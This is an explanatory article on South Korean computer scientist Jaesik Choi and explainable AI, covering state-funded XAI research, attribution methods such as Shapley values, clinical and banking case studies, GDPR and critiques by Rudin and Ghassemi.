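# Jaesik Choi on explainable AI and trust in Korea

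## Jaesik Choi and the problem of AI that gives no reasons

Jaesik Choi is a South Korean computer scientist who works on explainable AI (XAI), methods that show people why an AI system produced a given output. He is a professor at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and since July 2017 he has directed the XAI research centre that the Korean science ministry set up. He also runs INEEJI, a company that sells explainable AI to manufacturers. In interviews, lectures and policy statements, he argues that an AI system must give reasons for its decisions before people can rely on it where money, health or lives are at stake.

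Choi received his doctorate from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2012. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he joined UNIST, a science and technology university in the industrial city of Ulsan, in July 2013 and moved to KAIST in September 2019. He had founded INEEJI in January 2019, while still at UNIST. In Ulsan he also began a long collaboration with the steelmaker POSCO, for which his group used neural networks to estimate the temperature of molten iron in a blast furnace. Choi reports on his web page that in November 2025 he joined the government's National AI Strategy Committee and became the leader of its task force on AI in manufacturing.

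His mix of state research, factory work and public office helps explain why Korean journalists and officials turn to him. In June 2025, for example, The Asia Business Daily interviewed him as an expert on the future of Korean manufacturing for *From Mass Production to the Era of AI-driven Ultra-Precision*.

By then, trust in AI was an established subject of Korean policy. In January 2021 a start-up withdrew its chatbot Iruda about a month after launch, following complaints about hateful remarks and the handling of personal data. That May, government ministries jointly issued a national strategy for trustworthy AI, 관계부처 합동's *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021). They cited a poll in which a Seoul youth network had asked 456 citizens whether they would leave an important personal decision to AI. Only 55 (12 per cent) said yes. The poll was small, and it did not show that explanations would overcome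 this reluctance.

### Why a neural network is a black box

Suppose a bank trains a small neural network to predict whether a borrower will default. The network takes in 20 facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. These go to a first layer of 100 units, whose results go to a second layer of 50. The second layer feeds a single output, the predicted probability of default. Each unit in the two layers multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network has 20 × 100 + 100 × 50 + 50 = 7,050 weights.

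Nobody at the bank chooses the weights. They start as random values. The computer then compares the network's predictions with what happened to past loans and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times.

An applicant gets a score of 0.31, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.20. A loan officer could print all 7,050 weights and redo the arithmetic to get 0.31 again, but the printout would contain no rule such as "refuse anyone with three missed payments". Income enters 100 sums, raising some and lowering others. Any negative sum becomes zero, so the other nineteen facts help determine which sums count. An extra million won of income can therefore help one applicant a lot and another hardly at all.

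Engineers call a model like this a black box, meaning that people can see its outputs but can't follow how it reached them. A model can be a black box even to someone who has every number in front of them, as the bank in the example does. The problem also extends beyond neural networks. Between 2019 and 2021, according to his CV, Choi had a contract with KEB Hana Bank to explain a model that predicted late payment on corporate loans. The bank had built it with XGBoost, a method that adds up the scores of many small decision trees. A person can read any one of the trees but can't follow how hundreds of them combine to produce a prediction.

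최형규 wrote in *설명가능한 인공지능(Explainable AI; XAI) 연구 동향과 시사점*, an overview from Korea's software policy institute, that uncertainty about how deep networks reach their conclusions had slowed their adoption wherever life and dignity are involved. He added that explainable AI had so far fallen short of people's hopes.

### Ways of getting a reason out of a model

The most common remedy is to leave the model unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards. Researchers call this post-hoc explanation. It usually takes the form of input attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. If the average applicant in the example scores 0.10, the refused applicant scores 0.21 above average, and an attribution method might divide that difference into +0.15 for missed payments, +0.09 for existing debt and −0.03 for income. (The best-known rule for dividing it is the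 Shapley value, which averages a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which features could be added.) The applicant learns which facts counted against the application. Similarly, a doctor who gets a computer's warning about a patient can see which blood tests triggered it and compare them with the patient's condition.

The weak point is faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches what the model computed. The attribution is a separate calculation about the model's calculation, and it can be wrong while looking sensible. Different methods can also give different attributions for the same prediction. Choi's centre has built an open-source framework to help users choose a method. According to KAIST, it detects the structure of a user's model, recommends explanation methods that fit it and evaluates the results. The user needs no expertise in explanation methods, but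 must accept the framework's measures of a good explanation.

A bank could instead replace the network with an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow. It might refuse applicants who have missed three payments in two years or whose repayments exceed 60 per cent of their income, and accept everyone else. The rules that decide the outcome also explain it, so the explanation is sure to be faithful. The customer can check the bank's facts against the rules, dispute those facts, or work out exactly what would have to change. A doctor could apply a similar model at the bedside with pen and paper. Two rules will miss patterns that depend on many facts at once, but how much accuracy a simple model loses varies by task, and researchers disagree about it.

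Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal parts and connections to find out what they compute. Like post-hoc attribution, it starts from a finished network, but it looks for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together perform an identifiable function. In November 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Reading AI's Thoughts* reported on such work by Choi's team, which traces how an image-recognition network forms concepts. The method connects two neurons if silencing the first changes the activity of the second and many of the same images strongly activate both.

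An engineer can use a circuit to find out why a network confuses two kinds of image, and perhaps which part to repair. But a circuit explains the network in terms of neurons, so it is much less useful to a borrower who was refused a loan and needs to know about missed payments.

The ministries' 2021 definition of explainability accommodated both of these people. A system qualifies if it presents the grounds for its judgement, and the process behind it, in a form that people can understand, or if someone can analyse how the result came about after a problem arises. Because the second condition is enough on its own, a bank could tell its customers nothing and still call its system explainable, as long as an investigator could reconstruct the decision later.

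### The state programme

Korea began funding this research on a large scale in 2017. The science ministry chose UNIST to run a project, led by Choi, on AI that explains its decisions. UNIST announced funding of about 15 billion won over up to five years. KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University's medical centre and the company AItrics were to take part. UNIST argued that AI that gave no reasons could not easily be used in share-price forecasting, military operations or medical diagnosis. Choi said the software would learn how causes and effects change together and imitate the way people explain things, in words or pictures.

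The centre opened on 25 September 2017. At the opening, UNIST (2017) said the centre was part of a national AI project worth 170 billion won and would receive up to 15 billion won from the state between July 2017 and December 2021. The city of Ulsan promised another 400 million won, hoping that forecasts of raw-material prices, with reasons given, would help local shipbuilders and refiners that depend on imports.

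Later figures for this first phase differ. Choi's CV lists 15.4 billion won, the state's maximum plus Ulsan's share. The ministries put the project at 18.7 billion won in their strategy, and neither document explains the gap. According to the same strategy, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was spending the equivalent of 183 billion won over the same years on a programme for transparent, robust and safe AI. Choi spoke at a DARPA investigators' meeting in February 2019 and published an overview of explainable AI that year with David Gunning, who had managed DARPA's programme on the subject.

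A second project began in April 2022 and runs to December 2026. KAIST calls it the Development of Plug and Play Explainable Artificial Intelligence Platform and gives its budget as 13 billion won over 57 months. The ministries had described the change of direction a year earlier. In the first project, researchers designed models to be explainable from the start, and the explanations were for developers. The second would add explanations to models that other people had built without planning to explain them, and would fit those explanations to the user, as a written report or in conversation. The ministries' example was an AI loss adjuster that divides the blame for a road accident and writes a report with its grounds. This post-hoc approach was practical because hospitals and banks already had models in use. It also made faithfulness a more pressing problem, because a tool that has to fit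 many models cannot rely on the design of any one of them.

Choi's *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the slides for a keynote at a workshop on medical imaging, gives a larger figure for the Korean government's investment in XAI, 45 billion won (32.6 million dollars). The figure appears without a breakdown on the slide about the second phase. Choi's two grants total only 28.4 billion won, so they can't account for it. It probably comes from the ministries' strategy, which sets aside exactly 45 billion won for plug-and-play explainability from 2022 to 2026, the amount that had cleared the government's preliminary feasibility review. The sum, the years and the technology all match, although neither document makes the connection. If so, the figure is a planned budget for the second phase alone, and Choi's own project accounts for a little under a third of it.

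Choi credits the first phase with 87 papers at leading AI conferences, 45 in journals, 37 patents (two of them registered) and 11 industrial projects. He also counts an international standard on explainability among the programme's achievements; another Korean participant, Jaeho Lee, submitted the proposal to the standards bodies ISO and IEC in November 2020. These results show an active research community, but not whether a doctor or a loan officer decides better with an explanation than without one, which is closer to what the centre set out to achieve. Choi wrote in *Welcome to XAIC*, the greeting on the centre's website, that users should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust is a demanding standard, because a good explanation must also lower people's trust when the system is wrong.

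### INEEJI and the public record

Choi has a professional and commercial interest in the demand for explanations. INEEJI raised 5.5 billion won from investors in May 2022 and 11.1 billion in December 2023. In March 2025 the science ministry recognised INEEJI's "predictive explainable artificial intelligence" as a national strategic technology. Choi says it was the first AI company to receive that status. His laboratory has also done paid research for Samsung Electronics, Hyundai, NAVER, POSCO and KakaoBank.

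Choi sometimes represents the university and the company together. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human*, a set of slides for a business forum, he appeared under both names and promoted an "INEEJI/KAIST" algorithm as one of the most accurate in the field. In another slide, he argues that sellers of AI have to win customers' trust by explaining the AI's decisions, whereas sellers of ordinary technology can rely on specifications and certificates. His commercial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, and a researcher who believed them might well start such a company.

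Public evidence of Choi's views comes from interviews, lecture slides, written statements and university press releases. A press release from UNIST or KAIST is good evidence of dates, partners and budgets, but weaker evidence of how well a technology works, since the university is announcing its own success. Slides leave out some of what Choi said and may include material he never showed. For example, the file of his 2025 keynote continues after the "Thank you" page with material on blast furnaces and glass-melting furnaces.

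Interviews come closest to Choi's own words, but English readers often get them in rough translation. A photo caption in The Asia Business Daily's 2025 interview names two KAIST professors, Choi and "JaeCheol Kim". Choi teaches at the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI, and the second name is apparently a mistranslation of the school's name.

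## 2017 to 2022: the argument that AI must explain its decisions

Choi's case for explainable AI was at first about which fields could use AI at all. UNIST justified his 2017 project by the needs of medicine, finance and the military. It predicted that doctors would have more confidence in a diagnosis if they could see why a system suspected pancreatic cancer or dementia, and that traders would receive a report explaining why to buy or sell.

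This argument was about adoption. An explanation that persuaded a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis would also increase adoption, but greater confidence is welcome only if the diagnosis is right.

In March 2018 Choi gave a reason for AI to explain its decisions that does not depend on how confident people feel. 최환웅's Bloomberg interview *피할 수 없는 AI…한국 금융시장 미래는 월街* (2018) was about whether Korean finance would follow Wall Street in handing work to algorithms. Choi expected that it would, but he said questions of responsibility would make it hard to invest clients' money, or make decisions on which soldiers' lives depend, based on an unexplained prediction.

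If a pension fund loses money on a forecast, its clients will ask why the manager bought, and "the model predicted a rise" gives them nothing to dispute. Hyundeuk Cheon describes the wider problem in *The AI Decision-making Dilemma*. People used to trace a mistake back through those who made, approved and carried out a decision, but opaque AI makes that chain harder to follow. An explanation lets the manager reject a bad reason before acting and gives the client something to examine afterwards, though contracts and courts still determine who pays for the loss.

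Choi also said in the interview that AI forecasts poorly when conditions change fundamentally and nobody has given it inputs designed for the change. He mentioned the end of the decades-long bull market in bonds, shifts in how prices move together, and the outbreak of war. An explanation could help in such conditions, because a manager who learns that a forecast assumes bonds rise whenever shares fall may notice that both are now falling. But the explanation shows only what the model relied on, so the manager still has to know that conditions have changed.

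### A fatal crash and a crime score

Twelve days after the interview appeared, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Choi cited her death in a lecture at a Korean business forum in 2020. In his slides, *Conditions for Trustworthy AI*, he asked whether people understand AI systems well enough and wrote that the mechanisms inside many complex systems are not transparent.

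The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed much of what happened from the car's records. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch the software dropped the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

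The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The company relied on the human operator to step in, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash it could not prevent. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

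In its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB said the probable cause was that the safety driver failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, weak state oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Choi's slide mentions that the safety driver was watching a television show.

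The crash is therefore a weak example of the black-box problem. A post-hoc explanation might have helped Uber's engineers find out why the label kept switching, and a live explanation could have helped only if the operator had been looking. But the switching was so dangerous because of ordinary design choices that people at Uber had made and could have reviewed before the car went on the road.

Choi's next case was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. He showed two defendants whose scores the news organisation ProPublica had reported in a 2016 investigation. The first, a white man with a prior attempted burglary, was rated a low risk at 3 out of 10 and went on to commit three drug offences. The second, who was black and had once resisted arrest without violence, was rated a high risk at 10 and did not reoffend. Choi concluded that AI is exposed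 to bias from its data, model and algorithm.

COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that experts had designed the score by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm. The COMPAS documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it, so publishing it would be a more direct remedy than explainable AI.

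An outside attempt to explain COMPAS may have misled people. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Using only those facts would not make the scores fair, but the example shows how a substitute model can reproduce another model's outputs while misrepresenting how that model produces them.

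The score is also prone to data-entry errors, because people enter its more than 130 inputs by hand. If they mistype 1 per cent of them, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. An attribution could show that the number of past arrests raised a score, but someone would still have to check whether that number was right.

COMPAS, an American system, is the only public-service example in the Bloomberg interview and the slides of the two lectures. Choi's argument could also apply to a Korean welfare office or court, but in these works he took most of his examples from finance, medicine, defence and vehicles.

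### What European law grants

In both lectures, Choi cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a sign that the demand for explanations had become law. In his 2022 slides, he wrote that Articles 13 and 14 give customers a right to "proper explanations" of AI decisions, and that Article 22 gives them a right not to be handled by an algorithm. The abstract for a talk he gave that October, RIKEN AIP's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the GDPR as a law that "mandates a right to explanation from machine learning models".

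The GDPR's text is narrower. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that makes automated decisions about people to tell them so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". This is due around the time the organisation obtains their data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 lets a person request the same information later. Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and it allows exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation but creates no right of its own.

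When Choi gave his lectures, lawyers were still arguing about whether the right he described existed. In the Taiwanese legal study *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, 黃 took a middle position on Article 15. In 黃's view, "meaningful information" includes the most important factors, the type of model, its performance and an outline of its training data, and can include information about people who received similar decisions. It does not include the weight of each factor or the source code.

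The EU Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Article 15 entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

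The ruling supports the substance of Choi's summary, though it relies on Article 15, which his slide did not list. It covers fewer decisions than his argument does. The same court had held in December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But Article 22 generally does not apply when a doctor or an officer weighs a prediction against other evidence and then decides, so Choi's argument needs a basis other than European law in those cases.

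### Shortcuts and certificates

In the 2020 lecture, Choi's best reason for requiring AI to explain its decisions came from a 2019 paper by Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and colleagues about "Clever Hans" predictors. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its questioners' body language. The researchers used input attribution on an image classifier that recognised horses, scoring each pixel's contribution to the result. They found high scores on a source tag in the corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried this tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse after the researchers removed the tag, and it identified a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

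An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault, because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tag. The attribution revealed it, and the researchers could check the attribution by changing the picture. Choi described the general weakness of such systems with a phrase from DARPA, "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

By 2022 Choi was making the point more broadly. He argued that certificates can establish trust in ordinary products, which he called deterministic, but that AI products, which he called fully or partly autonomous, have to explain their decisions.

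"Deterministic" is not quite the right word for the difference. A trained network can be deterministic as well, and the bank's network described earlier would give the same applicant 0.31 every time. The real difficulty is that nobody can write a specification that covers how the network will treat every applicant. Taken together, Choi's interview and lectures suggest an argument like this:

1. In fields such as medicine, finance and defence, a wrong decision can do serious harm, and a person has to answer for it.
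2. A model's good average record does not show that it is right in a particular case, because it may be using a shortcut or a pattern that no longer holds.
3. The person who has to answer for the decision should therefore be able to check the model's reasons before acting.
4. A black box gives no reasons to check, but explainable AI can supply them.
5. So people should not rely on AI in these fields unless it explains its decisions.

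Even if average records are fallible, people may not need to check the reasons for each decision. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials had shown that it did. A regulator could similarly test AI and certify it for stated uses. Choi's examples suggest that such tests could mislead, because a test is reliable only to the extent that it resembles later use, and a shortcut or a change in the market can break that resemblance. But this is also a reason for more varied tests and for monitoring after release, and it doesn't show that every user needs an explanation of every output.

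The lectures do not give enough support for the claim that explainable AI can supply reasons. Choi had already co-authored a more cautious account, a short overview titled *XAI* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019). *XAI* called explanations essential for many critical applications in defence, medicine, finance and law, but said researchers had no common way to measure whether an explainable system was easier for users to understand than one without explanations. It proposed asking users how clear and useful an explanation was, or testing whether it improved their decisions. Only the test of decisions would show that an explanation had done what Choi's argument requires.

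### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

Choi's lecture included a chart of performance against explainability, which offers a reason why a bank or court that has to explain its decisions might not simply use a model people can read. Deep learning sits at the high-performance, low-explainability end, and decision trees sit at the opposite end. The chart goes back to DARPA's programme on explainable AI. The programme's manager, David Gunning, was a keynote speaker at a ministry-sponsored symposium in Korea that UNIST announced as the *2018 International Explainable AI Symposium*. If the chart is right, choosing a readable model means accepting lower accuracy, and explaining a black-box model is a way to avoid that loss.

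Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized the chart, noting that it was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Gunning and colleagues called their version "notional" and wrote only that there "may be" an inherent conflict between performance and explainability. Choi still showed the chart in 2020, after Rudin had published the final version of her paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019.

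Her evidence against a general trade-off comes mainly from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. On such data, she wrote, complex models often do no better than simple ones once analysts have prepared the data well. Her example for criminal justice is a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

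- Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

These rules had error rates similar to COMPAS's on the Broward County data. A defendant could check them in a minute and object that age and sex should not count.

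Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the kind of work in which interpretability can raise accuracy. Algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team made larger gains when it could read a model's results, find mistakes in the data and correct them.

Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation reproduced everything the model computed, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a user may not know in which cases. Even an accurate attribution can leave out what matters. In one of her examples, the highlighted areas of a picture look almost the same whether they are meant to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky or why it might show a flute.

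The best reply from Choi's material is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Gunning and colleagues distinguished full explanations from partial ones, which show only important pieces of a model's reasoning. The attribution that exposed the horse classifier's fault was partial. It did not reproduce the classifier, but it led the researchers to the source tag, and they confirmed the fault by experiment. Rudin concedes something similar. She describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray equipment. She wrote that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model".

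The reply is strongest for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in performance and that interpretability is harder to define. She adds that designers can build some forms of interpretability into an image model without losing accuracy. In his Bloomberg interview, Choi suggested that AI could correct the detailed errors of a traditional forecasting model that gets the general trend right, such as one that predicts exchange rates from interest rates and other economic variables. This would be a compromise, because people could follow the main part of the forecast and would need a post-hoc explanation only for the correction.

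Rudin's argument is the stronger one for loans and criminal records. Simple models often do well on this kind of data, and the person affected cannot run experiments on the model to check whether an explanation is faithful. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A bank that followed this second proposal could still choose the black box, but it would have to show its customers and regulators how much accuracy it gained.

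## Explaining predictions in a hospital and a bank

Choi's early arguments did not settle whether an explanation helps the person who receives it. His group has since worked on explanations for hospital doctors, in a project on acute kidney injury, and for a bank that scores its customers by computer.

### Predicting kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. If they know it is coming, they can stop a drug that harms the kidneys or give the patient fluids. KAIST and Seoul National University Bundang Hospital therefore developed a neural network, PRIME, to predict whether a patient will suffer the injury within 48 hours. The network takes in the patient's age, illnesses and prescriptions, along with recent blood tests and vital signs. In his 2025 keynote,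 Choi compared its predictions with those of 11 people:

| Who predicted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 specialists | 32% | 47% |
| 4 physicians | 77% | 28% |
| 5 medical students | 60% | 33% |
| PRIME | 71% | 38% |

Recall is the share of patients with the injury whom the predictor flagged in advance. Precision is the share of flagged patients who went on to develop it. If ten patients on a ward will develop kidney injury and a doctor flags twenty, including seven of those ten, the doctor's recall is 70 per cent and their precision is 35 per cent. The specialists raised few false alarms but missed two-thirds of the cases, while the physicians caught most cases but raised many false alarms. PRIME came second in both recall and precision.

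*Assessing risks of acute kidney injury and glomerulonephritis* (이, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Seoul National University, describes the experiment in detail. The main comparison used 74 patients, 14 of whom developed the injury. The human results match those on Choi's slide to within a percentage point, but PRIME's do not. In the thesis, PRIME's recall was 78.6 per cent and its precision 27.5 per cent, so it flagged 40 patients and was right about 11. Choi's figures would fit a version that flagged 26 patients and was right about 10, but he does not explain the difference on the slide.

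PRIME's precision would probably be lower on an ordinary ward, because almost a fifth of these patients had the condition and precision falls when a condition is rarer. When the researchers tested PRIME on 4,501 admissions at Bundang at their chosen alarm threshold, recall was 42 per cent and precision was 21 per cent, meaning that about four alarms in five were false.

Choi's table compares predictions, so it can't show that explanations improved care. The thesis comes closer by testing how people judged patients with explanations. One to two weeks after their first attempt, the same 11 people judged the same patients again, this time with PRIME's prediction and the reasons for it, which were the top ten fixed facts, such as age and past illnesses, and the top ten changing measurements. Their average recall rose from 61 to 74 per cent, and they spent about eight seconds less on each patient.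 But their accuracy fell from 63 to 59 per cent, and they wrongly predicted injury for 45 per cent of the patients who stayed well, up from 37 per cent.

The specialists' answers show how well the reasons helped them check PRIME. The share of patients they flagged rose from 36 to 77 per cent among those PRIME flagged correctly, and from 12 to 45 per cent among those it flagged wrongly. Even with the reasons in front of them, the specialists followed correct and false alarms almost equally. The figures are rough because there were only two specialists, but they do not show the appropriate trust that Choi's centre set out to produce.

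Nobody in the experiment saw PRIME's predictions without its reasons, so the results cannot show whether the reasons made the specialists more or less willing to follow false alarms. A larger trial would not settle this either. Seoul National University Hospital's *Prediction and Management of Acute Kidney Injury With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised trial planned for 1,438 patients, would compare usual care with care by doctors who receive PRIME's predictions and, according to BiotechHunter's entry for the trial, the top ten factors behind each one. The trial was due to start in September 2023, but both registry copies list it as not yet recruiting.

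### What a ranking leaves out

PRIME's explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a form of input attribution. The method starts with the network's output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every input has a share. The doctor then sees a ranking of the inputs, perhaps with creatinine first and pulse second.

In the keynote, Choi complained that such a ranking makes a prediction harder to interpret. A doctor already knows that creatinine matters for the kidneys, but needs to know what is unusual about this patient's creatinine. Choi proposed "meta-explanation", which adds a medical reason to each item in the ranking. In his example, creatinine matters because its values are abnormal, and the vital signs matter because they have changed sharply since the previous readings.

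A doctor could act on this more easily, by repeating the blood test or looking for the cause of the change. But the added sentence makes a further claim about what the model relied on, which can be wrong or incomplete even when the patient's creatinine is abnormal. PRIME also receives a flag for each missing measurement, so its prediction could depend partly on a colleague having been worried enough to order a test.

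*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* reports a Korean experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians that supports Choi's view of what doctors prefer. The doctors made a decision about ordering blood products before surgery, saw a computer's advice, and decided again. They accepted the advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP scores, a common kind of input attribution based on the Shapley value. Higher acceptance does not mean that they ordered blood more appropriately.

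### The "false hope" objection

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), MIT computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explainability methods are unlikely to give doctors justified trust, transparency or protection against bias when they decide about an individual patient. They recommended testing a model thoroughly, both where its developers built it and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

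The PRIME project's developers trained their network at Seoul National University Hospital, where it had a recall of 24 per cent and a precision of 30 per cent at the chosen threshold. At Bundang, recall was higher and precision lower. A hospital needs these figures to estimate how many false alarms to expect, and it cannot get them from an explanation of a single patient's score.

Research on whether explanations help doctors is more favourable than the phrase "false hope" suggests, but much of it doesn't measure whether the explanations themselves help. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one of those 23, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis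 rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but the doctors had been given AI predictions along with the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the improvement.

A better experiment gives everyone the same prediction but varies the explanation. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported in August on one such experiment in *Nature Medicine*, in which primary care physicians and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions. Sometimes they received only an AI prediction, and sometimes it came with an explanation, such as a text written by a language model. In some situations the explanations did more harm than good, apparently because people found them too persuasive. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this risk the "white box paradox", meaning that a convincing explanation can create trust in wrong advice.

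Ghassemi still thinks explanations should help people audit and monitor AI systems to catch flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks. Choi's team seems to have done something similar with PRIME. It compared what the model had learned with what doctors know about kidney injury, and added missing information, such as whether a patient's drugs had side effects that could distort a reading (vasopressors, for example, raise blood pressure). Developers have time to test an explanation against the data before they act on it, but a doctor on a ward usually does not. Ghassemi's objection is therefore strongest in the situation Choi's accountability argument is about.

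### Faster explanations for KakaoBank

Speed matters more in a bank, where an employee deciding whether to block a suspicious transfer needs to know at once why the model flagged it. A customer refused a loan can wait a day for the reasons. In December 2025 KAIST announced that Choi's group and KakaoBank, a Korean internet bank, had developed a faster way to calculate such explanations.

The usual starting point is the Shapley value, from game theory. Suppose a customer has missed a card payment and a loan repayment. Either fact alone would raise the predicted probability of default by 0.3, but together they raise it by only 0.4, because both are signs of the same trouble. Counting the card payment first gives it 0.3 and leaves 0.1 for the loan repayment. Counting the loan repayment first reverses these shares. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so each fact gets 0.2, and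 the two shares add up to 0.4.

Two facts give only four combinations to try (neither, one, the other, and both), but the 20 facts in the earlier loan example give 2²⁰, or more than a million. A model also can't run with income left blank, so to "remove" income the method has to fill in a substitute value, called a baseline, such as another customer's income. An income of 3 million won a month may count against an applicant when the baseline is 5 million and in the applicant's favour when it is 2 million. As *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, a single model can therefore have many Shapley values.

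A bank can avoid depending on one arbitrary baseline by averaging the results from hundreds, but each additional baseline requires more runs of the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms that differ in how they remove facts and keep the calculation manageable.

The KakaoBank method, ABSQR, reduces the number of baselines. According to AlphaGalileo's *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times*, the researchers noticed that the results for different baselines largely repeat one another. If the results are arranged in a table with a column for each baseline, a few columns contain enough information to approximate all the others. ABSQR systematically selects those few and calculates in advance how much weight each should have. For a new customer, it looks up the weights for similar cases.

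On standard datasets from five areas, including finance and marketing, ABSQR was on average 8.5 times faster than algorithms that used every baseline, and at most just over 11 times faster. KAIST reported that it kept "up to 93.5%" of the slower algorithm's explanation accuracy. That is the best result, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy for a typical customer or in the worst case. KAIST called this accuracy sufficient for real use. Whether it is depends on the errors, since a change in the main reason for a refusal would matter to a customer, while a small change in every share hardly would.

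### When the shares should not add up

Choi has also criticised what the Shapley value measures, which a faster calculation does not change. In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) rewrote a fact's Shapley value as its effect on its own plus its average interactions with the other facts. In the example of the missed payments, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2. Each fact's Shapley value includes half of the interaction, so it is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

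Chang and his co-authors object that such negative interactions can make an important input look unimportant because another input can replace it. In one of their examples, an input that can contribute 7 to a total gets a Shapley value of 2.5, because three others can each contribute 6 in its place. Another input can contribute only 4, but it ranks higher, with a value of 3.25, because the inputs that could replace it contribute little.

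Their variant ignores negative interactions and keeps positive ones, so each missed payment gets its full 0.3. The shares add up to 0.6, although the score rose by only 0.4, so the variant gives up a defining property of the Shapley value. In return, its explanations single out fewer inputs. The variant also highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level" in a film review that a language model classified as negative, where the ordinary method highlighted only "hardly be".

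This trade-off is questionable for a bank. A customer who cleared up one of the two missed payments would lower the score by only 0.1, because the other would still count. The customer could not learn this from an attribution of either 0.2 or 0.3. Showing how different data would have changed the result, as the EU court suggested, is more useful here than either attribution. Chang and colleagues themselves warn that dropping every negative interaction could misrepresent some inputs where a fall in the output is meaningful in itself, as a fall in the probability of default is.

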